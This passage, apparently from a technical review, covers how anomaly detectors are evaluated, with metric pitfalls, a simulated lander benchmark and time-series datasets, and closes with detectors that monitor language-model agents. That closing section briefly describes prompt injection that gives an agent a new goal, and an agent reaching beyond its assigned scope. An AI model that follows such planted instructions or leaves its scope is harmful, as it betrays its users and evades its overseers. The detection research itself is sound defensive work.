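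McDermott and colleagues showed a related effect with two simulated groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%. They repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to a model's ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the first group and worsened it in the second. Results on real data were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positive cases, so the effect seems to require a large difference in those rates.

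*Resolving power* (2023) explains that if one detector has at least as high a recall as another at every false-alarm rate, both measures rank it first. The measures can disagree only if the detectors' curves cross, as they do for Detectors A and B. The paper also warns that small samples with few positive cases give an imprecise precision–recall curve. For a detector with a known use, it is often clearer to report recall at one or two false-alarm rates the operator could accept.

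### When anomalies look too normal

An AUROC below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score lower than normal runs. This can happen without a programming error. In the 40-step example, a detector that counts unusual actions always gives a score of zero to an anomalous agent that never takes such actions. A normal run also scores zero 13% of the time and scores higher otherwise, so the AUROC is 0.13/2, or about 0.06.

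Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.94. But it would lower the same detector's AUROC for the example's noisy agent from 0.99 to 0.01. An operator who doesn't know which kind of anomaly will occur therefore can't tell which direction to use.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, measured how often this happens in a common test for image detectors. They used three datasets, each with ten kinds of object, such as items of clothing or animals and vehicles. They treated each kind in turn as the anomaly and trained detectors on the other nine. The detectors were an isolation forest, Local Outlier Factor and one that measures the distance to the nearest normal images. Their input was either the pixels or the compressed output of an autoencoder.

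The researchers also calculated *neighbourhood leakage*, the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that show another kind of object. If ten equally common kinds were mixed at random, this would be about 90%. *Direction instability* is the share of kinds that don't fit the most common direction, counting an AUROC within 0.05 of chance as not fitting. The table gives averages over the three detectors.

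| Dataset and input | Leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | Direction instability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 24% | 3% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, compressed | 23% | 23% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 76% | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, compressed | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Imagenette, pixels | 78% | 43% | 63% |
| Imagenette, compressed | 84% | 50% | 63% |

In the two datasets with high leakage, nearly half of the anomalies were scored as more normal than the normal images. Many of these reversals were slight, since 43% of the AUROCs for Imagenette's pixels were close to chance (0.5). For CIFAR-10, only 13% of the pixel results and 3% of the compressed ones were that close, so small fluctuations around chance can't explain most of its reversals.

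Ascárate and colleagues argue that a better detector wouldn't solve the problem. A developer could find one that scores above 0.5 on a particular labelled anomaly, but it might only exploit a peculiarity of that anomaly. Their results don't rule out a better representation, because they tested simple detectors on only two kinds of input. Leakage seems to be a rough guide to how often reversals occur. It was almost the same for both versions of Fashion-MNIST, but the share of reversals was 3% in one and 23% in the other.

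That check used still images, without agents or actions, but a tester could apply it to trajectories by converting normal runs and policy anomalies into the detector's features and measuring what share of the anomalies' nearest neighbours are normal runs. With equal numbers of both, the share would be about half if the two were completely mixed. A share near half would suggest that the features barely separate the anomaly from normal behaviour, even if the detector's AUROC on noise is excellent.

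### Averages over kinds of anomaly

Local Outlier Factor's F1 scores on LunarLander were 22.2 for policy anomalies, which were flights by weaker agents, and 92.3 for flights perturbed with noise. The detector caught every noisy flight but missed 85% of the weaker agents' flights. A reader who saw only the average F1 score, 57.3, would expect mediocre performance on both.

Combining all the anomalies in one test doesn't help, because the result depends on the proportion of each kind. Local Outlier Factor's recall would be 58% with equal numbers of both kinds, but 92% with nine noisy flights for every flight by a weaker agent. Detector A's AUROC of 0.90 in the earlier example could likewise come from recognizing all noise but being unable to detect changed policies, if the test had four noisy runs for each policy anomaly.

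Averages can also exaggerate a method's advantage on a particular task. The introduction to the OIL-AD study reports an average improvement of around 14.15% in F1, which is the mean of the method's six leads over the best older detector. Its leads on the moon lander are only 1.4 and 3.4 points.

The false-alarm rate is an average too. A rate of 3.6% could mean 2% on ordinary taxi trips and 34% on the one trip in 20 that has to avoid a closed street. Honest drivers on those trips would repeatedly face suspicion. A tester should report separate results for each kind of anomaly and each important group of normal runs, and make the worst results easy to find.

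Even a ranking based on many tests may be less stable than it looks. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven simple detectors on up to 690 datasets, varying the choice of datasets, detector settings, random seeds and metric. Five of the seven came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 comparisons. For any one of the competitive detectors, at most eight random attempts were enough to find a comparison it would win. The choice of datasets and settings changed the ranking much more than the choice between AUROC and AUPRC did. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets, whereas the OIL-AD study has three.

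For time series, *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) found that metrics mostly agreed on the overall order of six detectors. But for 63% of the series, the top-ranked detector depended on the metric, even among the metrics the paper recommends. This result is coarse because it covers only six detectors, and the paper treats it as indicative. The two studies suggest that a tester should worry first about which anomalies the test contains, and that a narrow lead means little under any metric.

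### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a detector catches all 20 policy anomalies in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)²⁰. That probability falls to 5% when m is 13.9%, so a perfect score on 20 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 14%. To lower this limit to 5%, the detector would have to catch 59 out of 59, and to lower it to 1%, 299 out of 299. For larger samples, the limit is approximately 3/n when the detector catches all n anomalies.

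The same calculation applies to false alarms. At one abnormal trip in 1,000, the taxi detector needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% for half of its alarms to be right. To be confident that it meets this target, a tester would have to run it on about 3,700 normal trips without a false alarm. Normal trips are usually easy to collect, so testing on only 50 is hard to justify.

Small tests are also weak evidence that one detector is better than another. If one catches 17 of 20 anomalies and another catches 14, the 95% confidence intervals for their recall run from 62% to 97% and from 46% to 88%. A tester who uses both on the same trajectories can compare them more precisely by looking only at the trajectories on which they disagree. Suppose the first detector caught all 14 anomalies that the second caught, plus three more. If two equally good detectors disagreed on three trajectories, all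 three disagreements would favor the same detector a quarter of the time.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent. Twenty detours inserted into the same taxi trip don't count as 20 trips, and 20,000 steps from 20 flights don't count as 20,000 cases. For policy anomalies, the number of different policies also matters. If a single badly trained lander made all 299 flights, catching every one would show that the detector misses at most 1% of that agent's flights. But the test would cover only one changed policy, and the detector might miss every flight by an agent with a different goal.

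## Detecting an anomaly in time

A detector that catches every anomaly may still raise the alarm too late. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) gives the example of a weakening pump that spoils a batch of product every night for ten nights. A detector that flags the first night saves ten batches and one that flags only the last night saves one, but both get the same score if only the number of detected anomalies counts.

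If an anomaly begins partway through a run, the tester needs to know when it began, when the first alarm came, and how the score would have changed without the anomaly. Many scores rise during normal runs because the situation changes. A taxi's score may rise near the station, where traffic is heavy and tall buildings disturb the GPS, no matter who is driving. If the tester starts every anomaly halfway through the trip, a detector that reacts only to the conditions near the station will appear to detect the anomalies.

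### The moon-lander benchmark

Mittag and colleagues designed OOD-RL-Bench to report these things separately. It uses a simulated lander whose state consists of eight measurements (position, speed, tilt, rotation and whether each leg touches the ground). At each step, the lander can fire its left, main or right engine, or no engine. The same trained neural network, which had an average reward of about 230, controlled the lander in every run.

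Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs with each of nine disturbances. A run has up to 500 steps. The disturbance always begins at step 166 and continues to the end, which leaves up to 334 steps in which to detect it.

Five of the eight detectors are the Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, the autoencoder, PEDM and ensemble disagreement. The other three use several steps at once. One calculates statistics such as averages, slopes and correlations for a sliding window and measures how unusual they are. Another, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM, adds up how far an error eₜ exceeds its normal average ν plus some slack k:

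gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

If the error stays 0.5 above average and the slack is 0.2, the total grows by 0.3 per step and reaches 6 after 20 steps, even if no single error is unusual on its own. The last detector is based on the *Lyapunov exponent*, a measure of chaos. It finds the stretch of normal flight most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two separate.

Five disturbances each edit the stored record by adding noise, setting readings to zero, shuffling some readings over time, shifting their level and spread (a "regime switch"), or replacing each state with an earlier one. Four others each act on a live run by making the engine repeat one action, exaggerating every movement, exaggerating movements only when the agent commands the main engine, or exaggerating them by an amount that grows over 200 steps.

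### Comparing scores at equal times

Comparing the scores after step 166 with those before it, the obvious way to calculate an AUROC, can give a perfect result to a detector that ignores the disturbance. If the anomaly score is just the step number, every later score is higher than every earlier one, so the AUROC is 1.0 for any disturbance.

The *null baseline* exposes this problem. The tester takes undisturbed runs, labels everything after step 166 as abnormal, and recalculates the AUROC. A score that doesn't change systematically during a normal run gets about 0.5, while the clock gets 1.0.

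The *matched-time AUROC* avoids the problem by comparing the scores of each disturbed run with those of an undisturbed run that has the same random seed, over the same steps, from 166 to the end. The clock now gets 0.5 because it produces identical scores in both runs. For live faults, the two flights diverge after the onset, so the comparison also includes the fault's later consequences.

Most of the Lyapunov detector's apparent success came from the difference between early and late flight. Its raw AUROC, averaged over the nine disturbances, was 0.901, but its null baseline was 0.812 and its matched-time AUROC was only 0.539.

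Mittag and colleagues also suggest subtracting the baseline from the raw figure:

adjusted AUROC = raw AUROC − null AUROC + 0.5,

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. They present this as a diagnostic and not as a replacement for AUROC, and it does have a flaw. PEDM's null baseline was about 0.68, so even a perfect raw score of 1.0 would give it an adjusted score of only 0.82. Kernel density had a null baseline of 0.38, because its scores tended to fall during normal flights, and it could therefore reach 1.0. The adjustment favours detectors whose scores happen to fall over time.

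The matched-time AUROC can also underestimate a detector, because it pools all the steps after the onset. Suppose normal scores climb steadily from 0 to 10 between step 166 and the end, and an anomaly adds 1 to each score. Every disturbed score is higher than the normal score at the same step, but the AUROC is only 0.595, because disturbed scores from early in the window are lower than most normal scores from later. An operator could remove the trend by subtracting the average normal score for each step. This works if all runs follow a similar timetable, but taxi trips may not, since ten minutes into a trip one taxi may be near the station and another still in the suburbs.

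### Results by disturbance

The table gives the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each disturbance. The fourth column is the share of normal steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal steps. The *detection delay* in the last column is the number of steps from the start of the disturbance to the first alarm at the detector's actual threshold. If there is no alarm, the delay counts as 334 steps.

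| Disturbance | Best detector | Matched-time AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall | Mean delay |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Shuffled readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% | 0.0 |
| Delayed states | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 322.8 |
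| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45.3 |
| All movements exaggerated | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297.3 |
| Movements exaggerated with main engine only | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334.0 |
| Gradually growing exaggeration | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326.1 |

At the sizes tested, the first four disturbances are too easy to detect to reveal much about which detector is best. Results can depend strongly on size, as the exaggerated movements show. Mittag and colleagues ran PEDM at five levels of exaggeration, and the AUROC of 0.927 is from the highest, where every movement was 2.2 times its normal size. The AUROC was 0.714 at 1.3 times normal size and 0.608 at 1.15 times.

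The result for the main-engine fault probably owes something to the labels. The benchmark counts every step after the onset as abnormal, but the simulator exaggerates a movement only if the agent has commanded the main engine. Suppose a detector recognizes every exaggerated movement and the other steps look normal. If the main engine is in use on a share f of the steps, its AUROC is

f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.5 + f/2.

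With f = 27.2%, this perfect detector would get 0.636, the same score as PEDM. The study doesn't report how often the agent used the main engine, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the fault and how much from counting unaffected steps as anomalies. Labelling only the steps on which the fault acted as anomalies would separate the two.

Gradual drift has a similar problem. Twenty steps after onset, the exaggeration has reached only a tenth of its final size, but a detector that misses it gets the same penalty as one that misses the full fault.

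The stuck-actuator result depends on the detectors having received only the commanded actions, as in the follow-up study of fifteen detectors. PEDM therefore has evidence of the fault only when the lander moves differently from what the command should produce, which doesn't happen when the command matches what the stuck engine is already doing.

Kernel density doesn't need the action to detect the fault, because a lander that keeps firing the wrong engine soon leaves the positions and speeds of normal flight, and the density of its states falls. Mittag and colleagues therefore warn that the 0.919 measures how visible the fault's consequences are, and that the detector hasn't identified a faulty actuator. If the log had contained executed actions instead of commanded ones, PEDM would have had even less evidence of the fault, because the lander responds normally to the actions the engine executes.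 If the log had contained both, a trained detector would have been unnecessary, since comparing commanded with executed actions exposes the fault the first time they differ.

### A good ranking with a late alarm

The next table gives each detector's averages over the nine disturbances.

| Detector | Null baseline | Matched-time AUROC | Mean delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PEDM | 0.68 | 0.874 | 271.9 |
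| Window statistics | 0.64 | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.38 | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.67 | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.46 | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov | 0.81 | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.64 | 0.495 | 145.5 |

PEDM separates disturbed from normal steps best but raises its alarm last. The delay comes as much from its threshold as from the model. The threshold is the highest score on a held-out set of normal steps, whereas most of the other detectors use a high percentile of normal scores. A disturbed step can easily score higher than its normal counterpart without exceeding that maximum, so PEDM often doesn't raise an alarm until late in the run. For the exaggerated movements, window statistics had almost the same AUROC as PEDM (0.899 against 0.927) but raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

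The average delay also doesn't show how often a detector never raised an alarm. PEDM's average of 272 steps could mean that it usually responds after about 272 steps, or that it responds at once in 19% of runs and never in the other 81%. An operator would treat these two cases very differently. Reporting the share of runs with no alarm and the median delay in the rest would be clearer.

A short delay may only reflect frequent false alarms, as in Danesh and Fern's cart-and-pole test. Independent random alarms on 1% of steps would give an average delay of about 96 steps here, shorter than that of seven of the eight real detectors. Window statistics, for example, had the shortest detection delay on the delayed states, 73 steps, but an AUROC of only 0.533, so it would probably have raised many of those alarms even if the states had not been delayed.

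To compare delays fairly, the tester has to give all the detectors the same false-alarm rate. One way is to find each detector's highest score in every undisturbed run, then set its threshold so that 5% of those runs trigger at least one alarm. An alarm before the onset of the anomaly should count as a false alarm, and the tester should decide in advance whether the run ends there or continues.

The benchmark tests one trained policy in one environment, and none of its nine disturbances changes the agent's policy or goal. PEDM's first place is therefore no evidence that it would detect a policy anomaly, and there is good reason to doubt that it would, because it predicts only the outcomes of actions. Every disturbance begins at step 166, so the results cover only faults that start in that phase of a run.

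A tester could add a policy anomaly to the same design by handing control at step 166 to a second agent that has learned to hover instead of land. Running the normal agent with the same seed would provide the matched scores. The detection delay should be counted from the first step where the two agents act differently, as with the two taxi drivers on the shared street.

### Credit for a whole segment

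Tests of time-series detectors often score *segments*, unbroken stretches of abnormal steps, because flagging part of a long anomaly may be enough. The most influential method is *point adjustment*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags any step in an abnormal segment, the tester counts every step in that segment as detected, then calculates precision, recall and F1 as usual.

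The reason for adjustment is that one alert anywhere in the segment may be enough for a timely response. Adjustment can have a large effect on the score. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises a detector's precision from 0.75 to 0.92, its recall from 0.20 to 0.79, and its F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

Random alarms benefit even more. Suppose a detector flags 1% of steps at random in runs like the lander's, with 166 normal steps followed by 334 abnormal ones. Without adjustment, its recall is 1% and its F1 is 0.02. With adjustment, a single alarm in the abnormal segment makes all 334 steps count as correctly flagged, and the chance of at least one such alarm is 1 − 0.99³³⁴ = 96.5%. On average, a run then has 322 steps counted as correctly flagged and fewer than two false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.98.

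The inflation is smaller, but still large, when anomalies are short and rare. With one abnormal segment of 100 steps in a record of 10,000, the same random alarms get an adjusted F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 without adjustment.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed, in theory and in experiments, that random scores can look like a state-of-the-art method under this procedure. Most studies used it at the time, so many reported improvements may have had little to do with better detection. The paper also introduced *PA%K*, which adjusts a segment only if the detector has flagged at least K percent of it. In tests on synthetic data in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, *PA%K* lowered the F1 of random scores from 0.90 to 0.28 at K = 20 and to 0.18 at K = 50.

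PA%K depends on how much of the anomaly the detector flagged, not how soon. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes two variants of point adjustment that account for timing. The first counts a segment as detected only if an alarm comes within its first k steps. The second gives credit only from the first correct alarm onwards. If the first alarm comes on the 61st of the lander's 334 abnormal steps, ordinary point adjustment gives credit for all 334 steps and the second variant for 274. If k is 50, the first variant gives no credit.

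When any warning during the anomaly is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends the *composite F-score*, which combines the share of segments detected with the precision over individual steps. In the record of 10,000 steps, the random alarms detect the segment 63% of the time, but only 1% of the flagged steps are abnormal, so the composite score is about 0.02. The score works less well on the lander's runs, where two-thirds of the steps are abnormal and even random alarms have a precision of 67%.

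### Tolerance for alarms that come early or late

Other replacements give partial credit for near misses. The *affiliation* score measures how far each alarm is in time from the nearest anomaly. *Volume under the surface* (VUS) adds a buffer on both sides of each anomaly, gives reduced credit for alarms in the buffer, and averages the result over all thresholds and a range of buffer lengths. One version uses the ROC curve, and another, VUS-PR, uses precision and recall.

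*Did We Actually Fix It?* tested whether detectors without any skill could exploit these metrics, and found that their success depends on how many attempts they get. An attempt succeeded if it reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors. On 250 series, one random attempt succeeded on at most 11% under any of the replacement metrics. The table shows the results of making 41 attempts and reporting only the best.

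| Metric | One attempt | Best of 41 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 98% |
| VUS, ROC version | 4% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 8% |

When random scores rank one short anomaly against thousands of normal steps, their AUROC varies widely around 0.5, so with enough attempts one will look good. The area under the precision–recall curve stays close to the tiny base rate in nearly every attempt. Precision–recall measures don't always have this advantage, since the VUS-PR of random scores rose to 25% on another benchmark where anomalies were more common. Many researchers train a detector with several random seeds, and reporting only the best seed inflates its result in the same way.

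Buffers also inflate results somewhat. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that random scores had an average VUS-PR of 0.03 without a buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 steps. Their alternative, AutoVUS, chooses a buffer for each anomaly and detector based on how far the score exceeds what random scores would get. AutoVUS gave the random scores 0.04.

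Tolerance in timing makes sense when people have labelled the data by eye and can't agree on where an anomaly begins. In a simulator, the tester knows the exact step where it begins, so tolerance before that step would reward alarms raised before there was anything to detect. A test with manufactured anomalies should therefore allow tolerance only after the onset, if at all.

### Flaws in the benchmark data

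A better metric can't fix a test whose data are too easy or whose labels are wrong. Wu and Keogh described four flaws in popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA, Numenta and others.

The first is triviality. They could solve 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86%) with a single line of code, typically one that flags an unusually large jump between neighbouring values. They searched for the best constants separately for each series, which an operator without labels couldn't do, so the one-liners aren't practical detectors. But a series that one line of code can solve isn't evidence that a complicated neural network is needed.

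The second flaw is an unrealistic density of anomalies. In some of the NASA series, more than half of the test data is one continuous anomaly. Point adjustment inflates scores most on such data, because a random alarm is likely to fall inside the anomaly.

A third problem is wrong labels. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that found only these unlabelled events would score zero. Wu and Keogh also attribute the anomaly labelled as the New York marathon to the clock change on the same day.

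The fourth, *run-to-failure bias*, is the time-series version of the problem that the null baseline exposes. Many recordings end soon after something breaks, so anomalies cluster near the end, and a detector that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) notes that this bias may be partly unavoidable, because systems usually work normally before they fail. A tester who creates the anomalies can avoid it by choosing their onset at random and including runs without anomalies.

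Wu and Keogh released their own archive, in which every test series contains exactly one anomaly. The detector must locate it, and its score is the percentage of series it gets right. Some anomalies are natural and confirmed by a second sensor, such as an abnormal heartbeat in a pulse signal that also appeared in a simultaneous electrocardiogram. Others are artificial but plausible, such as one step by a patient's weak left foot inserted into a record of the right foot. Because every series contains an anomaly, the archive doesn't test whether a detector can recognize a normal run. Wu and Keogh acknowledge that testers must measure false alarms separately.

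### What newer benchmarks changed

The most widely used successor is TSB-AD, which *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced with 1,070 series from 40 datasets. According to *PaAno* (2026), a detector study that uses it, TSB-AD corrects inconsistent labels and allows more than one anomaly per series, at any position. This departs from Wu and Keogh's rule of one anomaly per series, which simplifies scoring but gives the detector information that an operator wouldn't have.

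*Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the protocol, in which researchers tune their detectors on 68 series and evaluate them on 530 others, so they can't choose settings based on the test results. The benchmark reports nine metrics, with VUS-PR as the main one. Point-adjusted F1 is still among the nine, but *PaAno* omits it. *TAB*, a 2025 benchmark, is also meant to standardize datasets and experimental settings.

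These changes make comparisons between time-series detectors more trustworthy, but Mittag and colleagues point out that such benchmarks typically don't account for an agent's actions. Without the actions, neither a dynamics model nor a detector of unusual choices can work. So even with corrected labels, TSB-AD can't be used to test whether a detector would notice that a taxi driver had turned the wrong way on purpose.

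## Tests for language-model agents

A language-model agent receives an instruction in words and carries it out by writing text and calling *tools*, which are programs that search a database, run code or send a message, for example. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, a study of detectors for such agents, divide a run into steps with three parts. The agent writes a *thought* rₜ, takes an action aₜ (usually a tool call) and receives an observation oₜ (usually the tool's output). With the instruction I at the start, the trajectory is

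τ = I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (r_n, a_n, o_n).

We can factorise its probability as we did for the taxi. Let hₜ be the instruction and everything that the agent has written or received before step t. Then

p(τ|I) = ∏ₜ π(rₜ, aₜ|hₜ) × ∏ₜ P(oₜ|hₜ, aₜ).

The language model supplies the policy terms and the tools supply the transition terms. The language model's choice depends on the whole history, whereas the taxi driver's depended only on the current state. A driver who steers back to the usual route after a random turn is in the same position as before, but a mistaken thought or a false tool output stays in the language model's input and can affect every later choice.

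### When damage leads to a new plan

Suppose an airline's agent has to cancel one customer's booking and refund the fare. If it also competently looks up other customers' bookings, it has left its assigned scope, and the run is a policy anomaly. If a tool times out, a call contains a mistyped booking number, or the agent repeats the same search five times, the run corresponds to a perturbed anomaly, because it is damaged but the agent's goal has not changed.

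Loops fit this scheme badly because an agent can fall into one without outside interference. The repetition then comes from the agent's own policy, and it counts as damage only because the agent's goal hasn't changed.

A more serious problem is that one damaged step can change the rest of the run. Suppose the search tool returns the wrong customer's record, and the agent then cancels that customer's booking, refunds the fare and sends a confirmation. Only one observation is wrong, and every later choice is sensible given the history. A detector that scores each action given the full history may therefore find nothing unusual after the wrong record, while one that compares each action with the original instruction could flag all the later steps.

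In a *prompt injection*, someone places instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. If the agent follows them, the altered observation has given it a new goal, so the run contains both a disturbance and an abnormal plan. If the agent ignores them, the run contains a disturbance but the plan is normal. *DriftNet* (2026), which presents a detector for prompt injection, points out that an earlier labelling scheme counts these resisted attacks as safe. A test should put them in their own category, because they show whether a detector responds to the disturbance or to its effect on the agent. Testers should therefore label where a disturbance enters a run and which goal the later steps serve.

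### Corrupting a correct run

Liu and colleagues built a dataset, TrajBench, from correct runs in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. They made each anomaly as follows:

1. They chose a step, preferably in the middle of the run, and corrupted it.
2. They had a strong language model write the rest of the run in a way that was consistent with the corruption.
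3. They labelled the run as anomalous and the corrupted step as its first error.

The dataset pairs 31,742 anomalous runs with the correct runs they came from. About a third of the anomalies are task failures, which start with a flawed thought or a wrong tool call. Another third are inefficient runs with an inserted loop or detour that doesn't affect the result. In the rest, the agent continues after the task has become impossible or been completed. When people checked 500 of the samples, they agreed with 96.2% of the labels for the type of anomaly and 94.5% of those for the step.

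TrajBench's anomalies start as perturbations, but in many of them the error leads the agent to a new plan. The model that wrote the rest of each run had to stay consistent with the error, so the method doesn't produce runs in which the agent notices and corrects a mistake. An operator would want to know whether a detector wrongly flags such recoveries.

Liu and colleagues made the study's detector, also called TrajAD, by further training Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on labelled runs. The table compares it with four models that had no such training. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for anomalous runs and the F1 for normal runs. To locate an error correctly, a model had to name the exact step and describe the error in words at least loosely similar to the reference. All figures are percentages.

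| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Error located |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3 Mini | 67.8 | 28.5 | 30.7 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.6 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 5.8 |
| TrajAD | 82.9 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 53.8 |

Unlike most detectors discussed so far, TrajAD was trained on examples of the same three types of anomaly it was tested on. Liu and colleagues also trained it without any of the physical tasks. Its macro-F1 on those tasks barely fell, from 83.8% to 83.1%, but the share of errors it located fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. TrajAD could therefore detect these anomalies in a new kind of task, but the experiment didn't test it on new kinds of anomaly.

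Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models fail to locate errors regardless of size, but the largest model they tested has only eight billion parameters. Who&When Pro, another benchmark, also inserts a single error at a known step of a correct run. According to figures cited in *TripletAD* (2026), leading language models without special training reach step accuracies of up to 73.9% on Who&When Pro's text runs. The benchmarks and scoring rules differ, so we can't compare the figures directly, but larger models can evidently locate many inserted errors.

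TrajBench's normal runs also differ from its task failures in who wrote them. The normal runs are unedited originals, but a language model wrote the last part of each task failure, so a detector could learn to recognise the change in writing style instead of the failure. To check for this, a tester could have the same model complete correct runs from an uncorrupted step and label the results normal, much like splicing two taxi trips that follow the same route.

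### Inserting steps into a plan

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) made anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into correct plans. In one example, a plan for a telephone customer is to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a landline. The altered plan also includes searching for new apps and checking for maintenance on phone masts. The plans list actions but no observations, so the inserted steps have no simulated consequences, and the anomalies are perturbed ones.

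Advani distinguishes *contextual* anomalies, which are sensible steps that don't belong to the task, from *structural* ones, such as a malformed tool call. The detector is a neural network with a training objective for each type. To catch contextual anomalies, it learns to place a task close to its own plan and far from the plans for other tasks, and to catch structural ones, it learns to reconstruct normal sequences of steps. On validation data, the F1 score was 0.82 with only the first objective, 0.75 with only the second, and 0.92 with both. Advani doesn't report these scores by type of anomaly, so it's unclear whether each objective catches the type it was designed for.

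The next table gives the results for 836 altered plans and 1,000 normal ones.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

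The isolation forest and the support vector machine did worse than flagging every plan, which would give an F1 of 0.63 because 46% of the plans were altered. They received only the average of the steps' numerical representations, which can hide a single bad step. Trajectory Guard did about as well as the language models but took 32 milliseconds per plan, while they took more than half a second. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of more than ten, which Advani attributes to compressing every plan into a vector of the same size.

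Advani also tested the detectors on 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Trajectory Guard caught 86% of the security runs and 92% of the failed runs. But neither set contains normal runs, so a detector that flags everything would catch 100% of both. Two of the language models caught all 184 failures, but we can't tell how many successful runs they would also have flagged. On the altered plans, Trajectory Guard's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of normal plans. If only 1% of plans were anomalous, about one in six of the plans it flagged would be anomalous.

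### Careless runs that nobody edited

*OpenClawBench* avoids the problems of editing by using 31,264 real runs. Six language models, working through an agent program called OpenClaw, attempted tasks from a standard collection of tool-use problems. The labels mark runs in which, for example, the agent committed to an answer on weak evidence, wrote to a file before resolving an ambiguity, or ignored an error and went on to a riskier action. Of the 31,135 runs that passed the automatic check of the result, 2,904 (9.3%) had such a label, so checking only results would have missed them.

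These anomalies don't fit well as either changed policies or random disturbances. Nobody disturbed the runs, and the agents were still working on their assigned tasks, but carelessly. The same policy produced the normal and the anomalous runs, so there is no second policy to compare it with. If a model habitually writes to files before checking anything, a detector trained on that model's usual runs will classify the habit as normal, so catching it requires a standard that doesn't come from those runs.

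The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on labelled runs and compared it with the same model without this training and with GPT-5.4. Of the 2,646 test runs, 14.8% were anomalous. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 0.241 | 0.813 | 0.372 | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.289 | 0.813 | 0.426 | 35% |
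| Gemma 3 12B, trained | 0.660 | 0.813 | 0.729 | 7% |

All three detectors caught the same share of anomalies, so the trained model did better only because it raised fewer false alarms. It also did well on an unfamiliar agent. Removing all the runs by one of the six models from the training data lowered the F1 on that model's runs only from 0.793 to 0.767.

Much of GPT-5.4's disadvantage may come from instructions that didn't specify which kinds of carelessness the labels cover. On 300 human-labelled runs, adding a guide to the categories raised its F1 from 0.286 to 0.557 and raised another model's, MiniMax-M3's, from 0.303 to 0.704. A large model without clear instructions is therefore a poor baseline for a smaller one that has learned the labelling rules from thousands of examples.

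The labels are less certain than they appear. A language model produced them, and they agree with the human labels on 280 of the 300 runs (93.3%). But people judged 275 of these runs to be normal, so labelling every run normal would have agreed with them on 91.7%. The test also includes only runs that the language model labelled with high confidence, so it is probably easier than ordinary use. The researchers acknowledge using the test runs to choose the training schedule, so the F1 of 0.729 may be too high.

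### Rogue agents and early alarms

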